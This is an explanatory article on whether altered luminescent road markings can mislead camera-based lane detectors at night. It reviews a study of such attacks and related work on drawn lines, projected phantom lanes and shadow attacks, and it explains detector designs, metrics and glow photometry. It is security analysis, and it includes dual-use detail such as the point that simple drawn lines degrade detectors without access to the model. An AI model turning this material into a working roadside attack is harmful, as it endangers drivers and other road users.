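# Luminescent road markings as a night-time attack on camera-based lane detection

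## How does a car find its lane at night?

Many new cars can steer themselves along a marked lane. A camera behind the windscreen films the road ahead, a neural network finds the lane lines in each frame, and a controller turns the front wheels to keep the car between them. Automated lane centering steers continuously towards the middle of the lane, while lane keeping assistance only pushes back on the steering wheel when the car crosses a line. *Impact of improved lane marking properties on the performance of Lane Keeping* (den Otter, 2023), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, notes that the European Commission made lane keeping assistance mandatory for all new vehicles from July 2024, and that most cars on the market use a front camera.

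If a system steers by painted lines, someone might mislead it by adding another. At night, the added line could be a luminescent marking, which emits its own light while or after absorbing energy. The marking might draw the lane-detection network away from the true lane line, or the network might mistake it for a lane line where there is no lane. Whether either can happen depends on the light that reaches the camera and how the software processes it.

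### Light on the road

On an unlit road, almost all the light the camera records comes from the car's own headlamps. Asphalt scatters that light in every direction, and little of it returns to the car. Plain paint would do only somewhat better at such a shallow angle, so road crews drop small glass beads onto the paint while it is wet. Light bends as it enters a bead, reflects off the paint behind it and leaves close to the path it came in on. This is called retroreflection. The driver's eyes and the camera are both close enough to the headlamps to catch the returning light.

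Luminance is the light a surface sends towards the viewer per unit area, measured in candelas per square metre (cd/m²). Road engineers rate a line by its luminance per lux of headlight reaching it. A line rated at 150 millicandelas per square metre per lux has a luminance of 1.5 cd/m² under 10 lux, but only 0.15 cd/m² under 1 lux. The brightness of an ordinary line at night therefore depends on the headlamps, and it falls with distance, with wear and usually under a film of water.

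A camera can compensate for darkness by lengthening the exposure or raising the gain, but both have drawbacks. At 80 km/h a car covers about 0.7 metres in a thirtieth of a second, so an exposure that long smears the nearby road. Raising the gain amplifies the noise along with the signal. Part of that noise comes from light itself, because photons arrive at random. The count fluctuates by about 100, or one per cent, in a pixel that collects 10,000 photons, but by about 10, or ten per cent, in one that collects 100. Dim parts of a night image are therefore grainy, and a worn line can be hard to distinguish from the noise.

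Den Otter's field test suggests that darkness alone does not defeat lane detection. On a test track at Lelystad in the Netherlands, three new markings lay parallel to an old line of white paint, and three cars drove along them at 80 km/h, on dry asphalt one day and wet asphalt the next. Each car's dashboard indicator showed whether it had found the line. Over 414 valid runs, the detection rate reached 100 per cent only in complete darkness, with no street lamps or oncoming traffic, and it did so on both wet and dry asphalt.

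Oncoming main beams cut the likelihood of lane detection by a factor of about eleven. Street lamps helped slightly when there was oncoming traffic, with the likelihood falling by a factor of 3.4 with the lamps on and 4.7 with them off. The thesis used logistic regression, so these factors probably describe odds rather than detection rates. Three cars on one track are a small sample, but the mechanism is simple. Glare in the lens adds light to both the line and the asphalt, which lowers the ratio between them. If the line has a luminance of 0.6 cd/m² and the asphalt 0.1, the ratio is six to one, but glare equivalent to 0.5 cd/m² lowers it to less than two to one. In *Inadequate contrast ratio of road markings as an indicator for ADAS failure*, Certad, Olaverri-Monreal and colleagues (2024) treat a low ratio as a warning sign that a driver-assistance system will fail.

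A beaded line on black asphalt is thus close to the easiest image for a lane detector to find the lane in. Any other bright stripe stands out just as clearly, but an attacker's stripe would have to compete with a true line that is also easy to detect.

Road authorities have begun to ask what markings should look like now that cameras use them too. An earlier European recommendation, described in the trade magazine Global Highways, was a line 150 mm wide with a dry retroreflectivity above 150 millicandelas per square metre per lux. Its designers considered only human vision, but several studies found that the line also suited cameras very well. Deegan and Jenkin (2026), in *Recommendations for Road Markings to Improve Machine Vision in Autonomous Driving*, warn that a marking optimised for drivers may work poorly for a camera in low light, in bad weather or where retroreflectivity is high.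 They make recommendations on spatial characteristics, colour, contrast and retroreflectivity, but not on emitted light. Deegan and Jenkin developed these proposals in line with the IEEE's P2020 working group on automotive image quality, and intend them to supplement the existing standards for human drivers, not replace them.

### From image to steering angle

The first stage is the lane detector, the model that turns a camera image into the positions of lane lines. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) write it as a function f(I; θ), where I is the image and θ is the model's parameters. Training adjusts θ to minimize the average gap between predicted and annotated positions over a set of example images. The objective includes no rules about paint or traffic law, so the detector learns what counts as a lane line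 only from those examples.

Parallel lane lines converge towards the horizon in the image, but a controller needs their positions in metres on the ground. The usual conversion is inverse perspective mapping, which He, Guo and colleagues (2024) set out step by step in *Monocular Lane Detection Based on Deep Learning*. The camera's internal geometry and its position on the car fix the direction of the ray behind each pixel, but not how far along that ray the road lies. The method therefore assumes flat ground and takes the point where the ray meets it. On a hill this assumption fails, and parallel lane lines spread apart or close up in the converted map even if the network traced them perfectly in the image. Some newer networks predict the lines directly in three dimensions for this reason.

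The planner then calculates a centreline between two lane lines, so it needs each line as a separate object, either an ordered set of points or a curve. For experiments on attacks, Sato and Chen (2021), in *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*, connected several detectors to the steering controller of openpilot, comma.ai's open-source driver-assistance software. They set the desired path midway between the left and right lines. If the detector shifts one line of a 3.6-metre lane by 0.6 metres and leaves the other in place, the midpoint shifts by 0.3 metres.

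The controller then steers towards that path. *Tube-Based Robust Control Strategy for Vision-Guided Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses a model in which the car's state consists of its distance from the centreline, the angle between its heading and the direction of the road, and the rate at which each is changing. The model also includes speed and road curvature, and the control variable is the angle of the front wheels. Many systems calculate that angle by model predictive control, which plans the steering that should give the best course over the next few seconds, carries out the first part of the plan, and then plans again. Steering moves the car and so changes the next camera image, which makes the system a closed loop. Errors in the loop can shrink, because the next frame offers a chance to correct them, or they can grow.

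*Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models* (Sato and Chen, 2022) described this chain of lane detection, lateral control and actuation as the industry standard. Some systems on the road no longer work this way, including openpilot. According to comma.ai's release notes for *openpilot 0.11* (2026), the company began shipping driving models that made no reference to lane lines in 2021. The current software still predicts lane lines, but only to draw them on the display. *openpilot 0.10* (2025) removed the last separate path optimiser, so the network now outputs the trajectory directly.

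When an attack on a system of the new kind makes a false lane line appear on the screen, that does not prove that the car's planned path is also false. However, the network produces the path from the same camera pixels, so a misleading stripe could influence the path without first being detected as a lane line. Austroads, the association of road agencies in Australia and New Zealand, points out that automated steering aligns the car by kerbs and shoulders as well as by painted lines.

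### Four designs of lane detector

Researchers group lane detectors by what the network outputs. *PoseDriver* (2026) lists four groups: segmentation, anchor-based, curve and keypoint methods. Zhang and colleagues count row-wise classification as a fifth, while *GLane3D* (2025) classes it as anchor-based.

A segmentation network labels every pixel in the image. *Spatial As Deep* (Pan, Shi and colleagues, 2017) introduced a well-known example, SCNN. For each of four lane lines, SCNN outputs a probability map and a score for whether the line exists. If the score exceeds 0.5, the software finds the pixel with the highest probability in every 20th row of the map and joins those pixels with a smooth curve. SCNN also passes information along the rows and columns of its internal maps, so it can continue a line behind a parked car or across a worn patch. The design uses a lot of computation, most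 of it on background pixels. Sato and Chen (2022) cite a reverse-engineering study that found a segmentation network in the Tesla Model S.

Anchor-based detectors start with a set of preset lines across the image. For each preset line, the network outputs a score and a sideways offset at each of several fixed heights, which bend the line to fit the marking. Several preset lines may fit the same marking, so many designs need a further step to delete duplicates. The row-wise variant divides the image into a coarse grid and picks the most likely cell in every row for each lane line. This takes much less computation, and one such network runs at more than 300 frames per second, compared with 75 for a segmentation network of similar accuracy. However, as *GFSR* (2026) notes, the row-wise method assumes that a line has a single sideways position in each row, which is not true of a nearly horizontal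 line.

A curve-fitting detector outputs an equation for each line, commonly x = ay³ + by² + cy + d, where y is the height in the image and x the sideways position, so four numbers describe a whole line. Earlier versions of openpilot used this approach because it could run on a device like a smartphone. It tends to be less accurate. PolyLaneNet, a network of this kind, has a published accuracy of 88.62 per cent on a standard benchmark, compared with 96.53 per cent for SCNN. It is also biased towards straight lines, since most lines in its training images are straight. Some later designs instead predict the control points of a Bézier curve, which are easier to learn than coefficients.

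Keypoint detectors find separate points on the markings and then group them into lines. One method predicts each point's offset from the start of its line and groups the points whose offsets lead back to the same start. The approach handles forks and unusual shapes well, but it relies heavily on correct grouping.

A stray bright stripe would probably cause different errors in each of these designs. It could raise the lane probabilities in part of a probability map or pull a preset line toward it. It could tilt an entire curve in a curve-fitting network, and a keypoint network might join points on the stripe to those on a real marking.

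### Accuracy and F1

Most studies score detectors with two metrics from the TuSimple challenge, a 2017 lane-detection contest that used images of highways.

Accuracy is the share of points on a predicted line that are correct. The scorer checks the line at a series of fixed heights in the image and counts a point as correct if its predicted horizontal position is within 20 pixels of the annotated one. A predicted line counts as a true positive if its accuracy is at least 85 per cent. With 48 heights, that means at least 41 correct points.

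F1 works line by line. Precision is the share of predicted lines that are correct, recall is the share of real lines that the detector found, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In an invented test with 100 real lines, a detector predicts 90 lines, of which 72 are correct. Precision is 72/90 = 0.80, recall is 72/100 = 0.72, and F1 is about 0.76. If an attack hides 20 of the lines that the detector had correctly found, precision becomes 52/70, recall becomes 52/100, and F1 drops to 0.61. If the attack instead leaves the 72 correct lines in place and adds 20 false ones, precision becomes 72/110, recall stays at 0.72, and F1 drops only to 0.69. F1 does not measure which attack is worse for the car.

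CULane, the dataset that Pan and colleagues collected in Beijing, uses a different test for a correct line. The scorer draws the predicted and annotated lines as strips 30 pixels wide, then divides the area they share by the total area they cover, a ratio called intersection over union. Pan and colleagues reported results at a loose threshold of 0.3 and a strict one of 0.5. In one configuration, the same network on the same images had an F1 of 80.9 at the loose threshold and 71.6 at the strict one, so an F1 score is hard to interpret without its threshold.

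Sato and Chen object to both measures because neither was designed for driving. A detected line that is 25 pixels off but parallel to the real one may still keep the car in its lane, yet it scores zero. A point just in front of the bumper counts the same as one near the horizon. The far line of the neighbouring lane also counts the same as the line beside the car, although missing the nearer line can make the software mistake the far one for the edge of its own lane. In 2022 they compared the conventional scores with the furthest a simulated car strayed from the lane centre. On ordinary images, detectors with better scores tended to let the car stray further, with a correlation of at least 0.55 in absolute value. A fall in F1 under attack is evidence that the detector erred, but only weak evidence of where the car would have gone.

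### How a luminescent marking differs from ordinary paint

Glowing paint is either phosphorescent or fluorescent. Phosphorescent paint stores energy while light falls on it and releases it slowly, so it glows for minutes or hours after the light has gone, fading from the start. Fluorescent paint glows only while a suitable light, often ultraviolet or blue, shines on it, and stops almost at once when that light is removed. Road authorities have tried phosphorescent lines on public roads as a safety measure.

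Beads send light back to the headlamps, whereas a luminescent surface emits in all directions and looks about equally bright from the driver's seat, the verge and an oncoming car. A phosphorescent line also glows without headlamps. Doubling the distance to a line cuts the headlight reaching it to roughly a quarter, and the luminance of a beaded line falls with it. A phosphorescent line has the same luminance at 80 metres as at 20, although it fills fewer pixels. It is therefore most likely to match the brightness of ordinary paint at or beyond the edge of the beam, and least likely to do so close to the car, where the beaded line in the earlier example reached 1.5 cd/m².

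Luminescent markings also differ in colour from retroreflective ones, which return light of roughly the headlamps' colour, modified by the paint. Luminescent material emits light in its own band, often green or blue-green. A detector might use that difference to reject a luminescent line, but only if it had learned to use colour during training.

### The vocabulary of attacks

A physical adversarial attack deliberately changes the real scene, without touching the car's software, to make a perception model err. Researchers classify these attacks by what the attacker can find out about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's internal parameters and can calculate how each small change to a pattern would alter the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks those parameters and has to try patterns and observe the results, or rely on general knowledge of what such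 models respond to.

Access to a detector's parameters can make an attack much more effective. In 2021 Sato and Chen tested four lane detectors on images with simulated patches of dirty-looking road surface. LaneATT, an anchor-based network, was 94 per cent accurate on the unaltered images. Patches designed using its parameters lowered that to 51 per cent, while patches designed by repeatedly querying it lowered it only to 87 per cent. Lines drawn on the road in a black-box attack, which are far simpler to make than an optimised patch, lowered it to 78 per cent. Lane detectors are built to find lines, so a drawn line can reduce their accuracy even if the attacker knows nothing about the network.

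These were digital experiments, in which researchers altered images on a computer. In a physical experiment, a real camera views a real object, with the noise, glare and blur of an actual night. In either kind, researchers can measure only the detector's output or run a closed-loop test, in which that output steers the car and so changes the next image.

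## What did the experiments with luminescent markers find?

The direct evidence that a glowing line can mislead a lane detector comes from one study, *Beyond the Glow* (Mitra, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2025). The researchers attacked lane-detection networks with luminescent markings, first in digital experiments and then in front of a real camera. The six authors, from the University of Texas at Arlington and Clemson University, presented the paper in Seattle on 12 August 2025 at VehicleSec, a vehicle security symposium run by the computing association USENIX. USENIX's *VehicleSec '25 Technical Sessions* (2025) lists the 16-page paper without the "WIP" (work in progress) or "Short" label that some other papers carry.

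According to the abstract, the models failed completely in the worst cases of the digital experiments and about 33 per cent of the time in the best. The abstract also states that physical experiments on a device running openpilot confirmed the risk, but it gives no failure rate for them. It does not name the detectors, give the number of images or define a failure, which limits what anyone can conclude from the 33 per cent figure.

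### What the attack changes

Road authorities have introduced luminescent lines to help drivers at night. In their attack, Mitra and colleagues alter what they call the "textural properties" of these markers, so that the network misdetects the lane.

Texture usually means fine variation across a surface, such as speckle or a repeating pattern. In that sense, the attack would hide a pattern inside a line that otherwise looks normal. In computer graphics, texture means the whole image wrapped around an object, including its overall colour and brightness, so the attack could be as simple as a dimmer line or one in an unexpected colour.

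A camera would have difficulty resolving a fine pattern. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, mounted 1.3 metres above a flat road, a line 150 mm wide spans 15 pixels at 10 metres, and one metre of its length covers about 12 rows of the image. At 40 metres, the line is less than four pixels wide and a metre of its length covers less than one row, so the camera blends most of the pattern into a single shade. Yet the glow contributes most to the image far from the car, where the headlamps are weak. Close to the car, the camera can resolve the pattern, but the headlamps probably outshine the glow. A pattern of more and less reflective paint would still show there, but the attack would then hardly depend on luminescence.

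The abstract is also consistent with an attacker either tampering with an official glowing line or painting a new one. Tampering requires a road that already has a glowing line. Painting could work on any dark road, but the lane detector would have to follow the new stripe instead of the existing line.

It is also unclear how much the attacker knows about the network. In a white-box attack, software can adjust the texture step by step to increase the detector's error, usually over many distances and angles so that the result does not depend on one view. Sato and Chen note that the original dirty-patch attack needs white-box access, despite its high success rates. If Mitra and colleagues optimised their textures on the same networks they tested, their failure rates are for an attacker with unusually good information.

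### Reading the failure rates

A failure rate depends on what counts as an attempt, which could be an image, a lane line or a whole drive. Suppose a detector loses a line for 100 consecutive frames of a 300-frame clip. Its failure rate is 33 per cent if each frame counts as an attempt, but 100 per cent if the whole clip counts as one. At 30 frames per second and 80 km/h, the car would have covered 74 metres without that line. If the 100 failures were scattered singly through the clip, the rate per frame would be the same, but the software could probably fill each gap using the frames before it.

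The failure rate is also more precise when there are more attempts. One failure in three independent trials gives a rate of 33 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 6 to 79 per cent by Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions. With 100 failures in 300 independent trials, the interval narrows to between 28 and 39 per cent. Even three failures out of three are compatible with a true rate as low as 44 per cent. Successive video frames are far from independent, so a test on thousands of frames from one drive may be much less precise than it looks.

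The threshold for a failure also matters, because under a cut-off like TuSimple's, an attack could count as a success whether it moved a single point or bent the line across the road.

The "worst" and "best" cases could be different detectors, scenes or textures. If they are detectors, the gap between them might help a manufacturer choose between designs. Earlier work offered little help with that choice. According to the workshop paper *WIP: On Robustness of Lane Detection Models*, researchers had tested dirty road patches only on openpilot's curve-fitting detector, and stickers only on the segmentation network in a Tesla Model S.

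Ordinary benchmark scores are a poor predictor of which detector will resist an attack. In the supplement to Sato and Chen's *Towards Driving Oriented Metric* (2022), the segmentation network SCNN did best on the conventional metrics, but the curve-fitting PolyLaneNet was the most robust under attack. Training all four detectors further on 100 extra driving scenarios did not change this. Mitra and colleagues describe their models as state-of-the-art, but that alone does not make a 33 per cent failure rate more or less surprising.

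If the cases are instead textures, complete failure may be the result for whichever pattern happened to work best. A fair test would retest that pattern on new images.

The most important missing number is the failure rate without an attack. In the best case, the attack would add only three percentage points if the same detectors lost the lane in 30 per cent of unaltered night images, but 31 points if they lost it in 2 per cent.

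Lane detection may be impaired or reliable before any attack. *LanEvil* (2024), a benchmark of 94 simulated cases of shadows and other "environmental illusions", recorded average falls of 5.37 per cent in accuracy and 10.70 per cent in F1 with no attacker involved. Shadows had the largest effect, lowering accuracy by 7.39 per cent. In den Otter's field test, however, all three cars detected ordinary lines on every run in complete darkness.

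The abstract of *AdvLIM-LD*, which describes an attack with flickering LEDs, gives a little more detail, which makes its figure much easier to interpret. It reports that detection accuracy fell by an average of 74.64 per cent in digital simulations across several detectors, which it names and classes by type. It still omits the baseline.

### The glow or the pattern?

To attribute the failures to luminescence, researchers would have to compare the altered glowing line with both the same glowing line unaltered and the altered pattern in ordinary paint. The abstract mentions neither control. The invented failure rates below show why both are needed.

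| | Ordinary paint | Luminescent paint |
|---|---|---|
| Plain line | 5% | 20% |
| Altered pattern | 45% | 60% |

In this example, the glow alone adds 15 percentage points, the pattern alone adds 40, and the two together add 55, the sum of their separate effects. The pattern would be the main danger, and an attacker could achieve most of the combined effect with ordinary paint.

If the patterned ordinary paint instead had a failure rate of 10 per cent, with the other three figures unchanged, the pattern would raise the failure rate by 5 percentage points on ordinary paint and by 40 on luminescent paint. The attack would then depend on the glow. Tests of luminescent paint alone would give 20 and 60 per cent in both situations, so they could not distinguish the two.

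Ordinary paint is worth including because the simulated lines that Sato and Chen drew on the road lowered a detector's accuracy without any glow. The comparison would also need at least one test in which both paints look equally bright to the camera. Otherwise, a difference in their effects might be due to contrast with the asphalt, which an attacker could also change by using a different shade of ordinary paint.

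The unaltered luminescent line had a failure rate of 20 per cent in the table, so installing glowing markings can cause lane detection to fail even if nobody attacks them. A road authority would want to know that figure before deciding whether tampering was the bigger problem.

### From simulated glow to a real camera

A physical test is especially important for a glowing marking because an ordinary digital image does not record absolute brightness. Its pixel values typically range from 0 to 255, and the luminance each value represents depends on the exposure.

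Suppose a camera with a linear response records asphalt of 0.1 cd/m² as a pixel value of 20. It would then record a line at 0.6 cd/m² as 120, and anything above about 1.3 cd/m² as 255, the maximum. A pattern that alternates between 1.5 and 2.0 cd/m² would therefore appear as a plain white stripe, while one that alternates between 0.10 and 0.12 cd/m² would produce a difference of only four, which noise may hide.

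A researcher who draws a glow into an image can choose any pixel values, including some that no paint would produce on a real road. To avoid this, the researcher would have to measure the luminance of a painted sample and match it to the camera's exposure. Phosphorescent paint also fades, so a simulation at one brightness represents only one moment of the night.

The physical experiments by Mitra and colleagues may have dealt with all this, since a real camera sets a real exposure. But "a device running Openpilot" could describe very different tests. The usual device is a small unit with cameras, a computer and a screen, which the driver mounts behind the windscreen and connects to the car, but it can also run on a bench. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024), by an overlapping group of researchers, used one both off the vehicle, facing a miniature road,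 and in a real car, which left its lane.

A bench test can show that the pattern survives the lens, the sensor and the noise, but not that a car would follow it at speed, when the marking is in view for only a few seconds. Whether a car would follow it also depends on the software version, since recent versions of openpilot do not steer by the lane lines on the screen.

The abstract links the misdetections to "safety violations". A closed-loop test that recorded how far the car strayed would support that claim directly. If the violations were instead inferred from the detector's output, the link would depend on the planner and controller behaving as expected.

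### Hidden lanes and false lanes

"Misdetection" can mean missing a line, misplacing it or detecting one that doesn't exist. Since the attack alters the markers, the simplest reading is that the network misses a real line or puts it in the wrong place. The abstract does not establish that the network detected a lane where none existed.

Researchers could test this by counting the predicted lines that match no real marking. A single failure rate can combine missed lines with false ones, which may need different defences. Making a detector more sensitive might help it find faded lines, but could also make it more likely to accept false ones.

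Other work suggests that a false lane line could plausibly mislead lane detection at night. Sato and Chen cite the "phantom attack", in which researchers misled a Tesla Model S by projecting lane lines from a drone in the dark. In Sato and Chen's experience, drawing a line is less effective than an optimised dirty patch, but they consider it the more severe vulnerability because it is so easy. These findings concern projected and drawn lines, so they are not evidence of what the luminescent markings did.

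### What a driver would notice

The abstract also contains no claim that only cameras can see the markings, which would be strange because they are made to be seen. *Forecasting the performance of luminescent road markings from laboratory measurements* (2025) describes them as an increasingly widespread way to improve visibility and guidance in unlit areas, though their visibility at night varies. Adding light to a dark road can also make an attack noticeable. In *Tricking Lane Detection*, Jing and colleagues (2021) criticise the phantom attack because a driver can easily notice it.

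It is more plausible that the driver sees the line but finds nothing wrong with it than that the driver doesn't see it. Someone used to glowing lines might assume an uneven one is worn. Automated lane centering relies on the driver to watch the road and take over when necessary, so an attack that looks like wear could be almost as dangerous as an invisible one.

Only a test with human observers can settle this, and it needs trials without an attack as a control. The shadow-attack researchers showed participants simulated daytime driving videos with and without an attack. In clear weather, participants missed the attack in 80 per cent of the trials that included one. They also flagged something abnormal in 14 per cent of the trials without an attack, so the 20 per cent response rate to the attack was not far above the rate of false alarms.

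A similar test of luminescent markings would have to take place in real darkness, because monitors have limited brightness ranges and a video cannot reproduce a faint glow on an unlit road. Observers would need to look through a windscreen with the headlamps on, after their eyes had adjusted to the dark. They should also see unaltered glowing lines for comparison, because a driver can notice the glow without noticing the attack.

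## How bright is a glowing line, and can a driver see it?

Whether a driver notices a phosphorescent line depends partly on the time of night, because the glow fades. A line can be easy to see at nightfall but hard to see by four in the morning.

### How the pigment stores light

One of the brightest and most common glow-in-the-dark pigments is strontium aluminate with traces of europium and dysprosium. Ultraviolet, violet and some blue light (wavelengths below about 450 nanometres) gives energy to electrons in the europium. Some electrons lose this energy immediately as fluorescence, while others get caught at irregularities in the crystal, called traps, until heat frees them. A freed electron can return to a europium ion and release green light. Physicists still disagree about the details of the trapping.

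The depth of a trap is the energy an electron needs to leave it. In the simplest model, electrons escape at a rate

rate = s × exp(−E / kT)

where E is the depth, T the absolute temperature, k Boltzmann's constant and s a constant of the material. Botterman and Smet (2015), in *Persistent phosphor SrAl2O4:Eu,Dy in outdoor conditions*, simulated an imaginary pigment whose traps were all 0.85 electronvolts deep. By this formula, such traps empty about 140 times as fast at 30 °C as at −10 °C. The pigment would flare and fade on a warm evening and barely glow on a frosty one.

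Real strontium aluminate has traps of many depths. Shallow traps supply most of the light on a cold night and deeper ones on a warm night, so the brightness varies little with the season. But the glow dims if the temperature falls during the night, because the remaining electrons are in traps too deep for them to escape at the lower temperature.

The pigment also stores little energy. A few minutes of full daylight fill the useful traps, and the rest of a sunny afternoon adds almost nothing. In the last hour before dark, the pigment loses energy nearly as fast as it gains it, so its glow dims as the sky darkens.

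### From nightfall to morning

Botterman and Smet used records from a Belgian weather station to recreate a July day and a January day in the laboratory. They put a thin pressed pellet of the pigment under a violet LED, varied the LED's output to follow the sunlight, and heated or cooled the pellet to match the air temperature. On both nights the glow was about 1 cd/m² when the LED went off. It fell tenfold within the first hour and about tenfold again by morning.

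A simple curve that fits those readings is

L = 1 / (1 + t/6.7)

with L in cd/m² and t in minutes. It gives 0.4 cd/m² after ten minutes, 0.1 after an hour, 0.027 after four hours and about 0.01 after eleven. The values for ten minutes and four hours are interpolations, not readings.

A line on a road would often glow less than a pellet in a laboratory, which has no dirt, wear or shadow on it. The pellet also stays dry, and the same pigment lost more than half its afterglow after two years in water.

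Martínez, López-Montero and colleagues (2023), in *Photoluminescent Applications for Urban Pavements*, charged painted samples of road surface under lamps and recorded their luminance for an hour. The first reading ranged from 0.063 to 9.6 cd/m², depending on the paint and the colour of the surface beneath it. On a black surface, the paints had only 4 to 25 per cent of their luminance on a white one, presumably because the black surface absorbed light that the white one reflected.

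The Spanish tests compared the paints with a Spanish standard for glowing safety signs. It requires at least 0.06 cd/m² after ten minutes and 0.0078 cd/m² after an hour, and the glow must take at least 900 minutes to fall to 0.0003 cd/m². The paints passed on white surfaces, but almost all failed on black ones. The 900-minute result is extrapolated from one hour of readings. After an hour, a paint that only just met the standard would be about a thirteenth as bright as the pellet in Belgium. The pellet is therefore a fairly bright example, though the best paint in the Spanish tests started out brighter.

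### The glow beside a beaded line

Two formulas give an ordinary line's luminance under headlamps. The European Commission's *Requirements for Horizontal Road Marking* (1999), the final report of a research programme known as COST 331, sets them out:

E = I / d²

L = R_L × E

E is the illuminance in lux at distance d, and I is the headlamp's luminous intensity in candelas. R_L is the rating, formally called the coefficient of retroreflected luminance, in millicandelas per square metre per lux.

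The COST 331 report gives 10,000 cd as a typical intensity inside the beam of a classical headlamp, and an R_L of 5 to 30 for dry road surfaces. The upper half of the table shows the values for one headlamp, with an R_L of 150 for the line and 15 for the asphalt. The last column is for a point above the low beam's sharp upper edge (the cut-off), where the report assumes only 1,000 cd.

Contrast here is the difference in luminance between the line and the road, divided by the luminance of the road, so a contrast of 9 means the line is ten times as bright as the road. The values for the glowing line come from the Belgian pellet. The calculation assumes that the line has no beads and returns no more light from the headlights than the asphalt around it, so only the glow makes it brighter than the road.

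| | 30 m, in the beam | 100 m, in the beam | 100 m, above the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illuminance | 11 lux | 1 lux | 0.1 lux |
| Luminance of asphalt | 0.17 cd/m² | 0.015 cd/m² | 0.0015 cd/m² |
| Luminance of beaded line | 1.7 cd/m² | 0.15 cd/m² | 0.015 cd/m² |
| Contrast of beaded line | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Contrast of glow after 10 minutes | 2.4 | 27 | 270 |
| Contrast of glow after 4 hours | 0.16 | 1.8 | 18 |

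Close to the car, the beaded line is much brighter than the glowing one. At 30 metres it is about 60 times as bright as a glow that has faded for four hours, and a second headlamp would double that ratio. In the beam, the two have equal luminance at about 61 metres when the glow has faded for ten minutes, and at 122 metres after an hour. On low beam, the glowing line becomes the brighter one at a shorter distance because the headlight falls away at the cut-off, which the COST 331 report places at roughly 60 metres for a centre line and 100 metres for an edge line. Beyond the cut-off, even a four-hour-old glow can be brighter than a beaded line.

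The ten-minute figures overstate how bright the glow would be on a road. In the laboratory the light was switched off abruptly, but outdoors the pigment is brightest while the sky is still lighting the asphalt. Once the night is fully dark, the pigment would need recharging to regain that brightness, and passing traffic recharges it poorly. Botterman and Smet simulated the headlamps of one car every ten seconds, which is busy traffic for the middle of the night. The pellet brightened sharply each time but faded back almost immediately, and it took several hours to become noticeably brighter than a pellet without traffic.

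The table also leaves out every light except the headlamp. A road under a full moon is more likely to have a luminance of 0.02 cd/m² than the roughly 0.1 cd/m² that Botterman and Smet give. By the European Commission's coefficients for diffuse light, asphalt needs one or two lux to reach 0.1 cd/m², and a full moon gives about 0.3 lux at most. A luminance of 0.1 cd/m² would mask the glow for most of the night, but even 0.02 cuts the contrast of the four-hour glow above the cut-off from 18 to about 1.3. Street lighting on a main road typically raises the asphalt's luminance to 1 cd/m², and the glow then adds less than 3 per cent.

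Rain shifts the comparison in favor of the luminescent line. The R_L of an ordinary line drops to a very low value when the road is wet, while the glow needs no headlight. A luminescent line would therefore have its greatest advantage on a wet, moonless road early in the night, provided that water had not already damaged the pigment.

### What a driver's eye can detect

High contrast is not enough if the target is tiny. The COST 331 report combines contrast and size in a quantity called the visibility level:

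VL = ΔL × α² / (A + B × α)²

ΔL is the difference in luminance between the line and the road, and α is the angular diameter, in minutes of arc, of a disc with the same apparent area as the line. A and B depend on the luminance of the road. At a visibility level of 1, an observer in a laboratory who knows what to look for and has time to look will probably detect the target. The report recommends a level of at least 10 for drivers.

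Its researchers checked the formula on a straight, unlit road in Sweden. Nine observers in their twenties rode at 90 km/h and pressed a button whenever a marking came into view. Average detection distances ranged from 40 metres for a broken line under weak headlamps to 257 metres for a wide, highly reflective line under strong ones. With a single visibility level of 7.2, the formula reproduced all 24 averages with a typical error of about 5 per cent.

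In the formula, a glowing line counts as twice the area of a beaded line of the same size, because the beaded line dims with distance and the glowing one does not. For a continuous line 150 mm wide that starts 100 metres ahead, the equivalent disc is 11.6 minutes of arc across for the glowing line and 8.2 for the beaded one.

Applied to the luminances above, the formula gives these visibility levels at 100 metres:

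| | In the beam | Above the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Beaded line | 13 | 2 |
| Glow after 1 hour | 16 | 30 |
| Glow after 4 hours | 4 | 8 |

After an hour, a driver should see the glowing line at least as well as the ordinary one. After four hours, the glow is below the recommended level in both places but still well above the laboratory threshold. Whether a driver sees it then may depend on how alert they are.

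These calculations assume young eyes and a moonless night, and the Swedish observers looked only at lines lit by headlamps. *Characterisation of Luminescent Road Markings* tested conditions closer to those on a real road. It measured how luminescent paints faded in the dark, under a dim light that imitated the moon and light pollution, and under flashes that imitated traffic. It also took measurements on a full-scale mock-up of a road, then used the COST 331 model to calculate what drivers would see. The results suggest that the markings could extend a driver's view beyond the range of the headlamps during the first few hours of the night, depending on the ambient light.

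Ordinary luminance probably understates how well a driver would see the glow, because the unit is based on the eye's sensitivity in daylight, when vision relies mainly on cells called cones. In dim light, other cells called rods take over, and they respond best at about 507 nanometres. The pigment's emission peaks at 520, so this shift makes the glow look brighter relative to the yellower light that a road reflects from halogen headlamps. Poelman, Van den Eeckhout and Smet, in *Seeing the light*, object to using daylight units for glowing materials for this reason. The conventional limit of visibility is 0.00032 cd/m². Botterman and Smet note that a fully dark-adapted eye is about 100 times more sensitive than that, but they consider the limit almost meaningless on a road, where the background is never black.

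A driver's eyes also never fully adapt to the dark, because of light from the dashboard, the lit road and other traffic. In *Photometry in the dark*, Poelman and Smet model someone in a building whose lights suddenly fail, leaving only a glowing sign to look at. That person's eyes can adapt further than a driver's, growing more sensitive as the sign fades, so the sign can appear almost equally bright for an hour.

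### Could a camera see a line that the driver misses?

The argument that only a camera would see the line depends on that handicap. A camera can adjust its exposure and gain within a few frames, but the driver may have just met another car. The COST 331 report estimates that one oncoming car in the next lane adds a veiling luminance of about 0.1 cd/m² to the driver's view. That reduces the visibility level of the four-hour glow at 100 metres in the beam from about 4 to 2. For a driver aged 60, whose eyes transmit less light and scatter more of it, the level falls to roughly 1.

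However, the same headlamps shine into the camera, and in den Otter's field test, oncoming main beams made lane detection much less likely. The camera would have a clear advantage only if it recovered from the glare faster than the driver in the few seconds after the other car passed. That is plausible, but none of these measurements test it.

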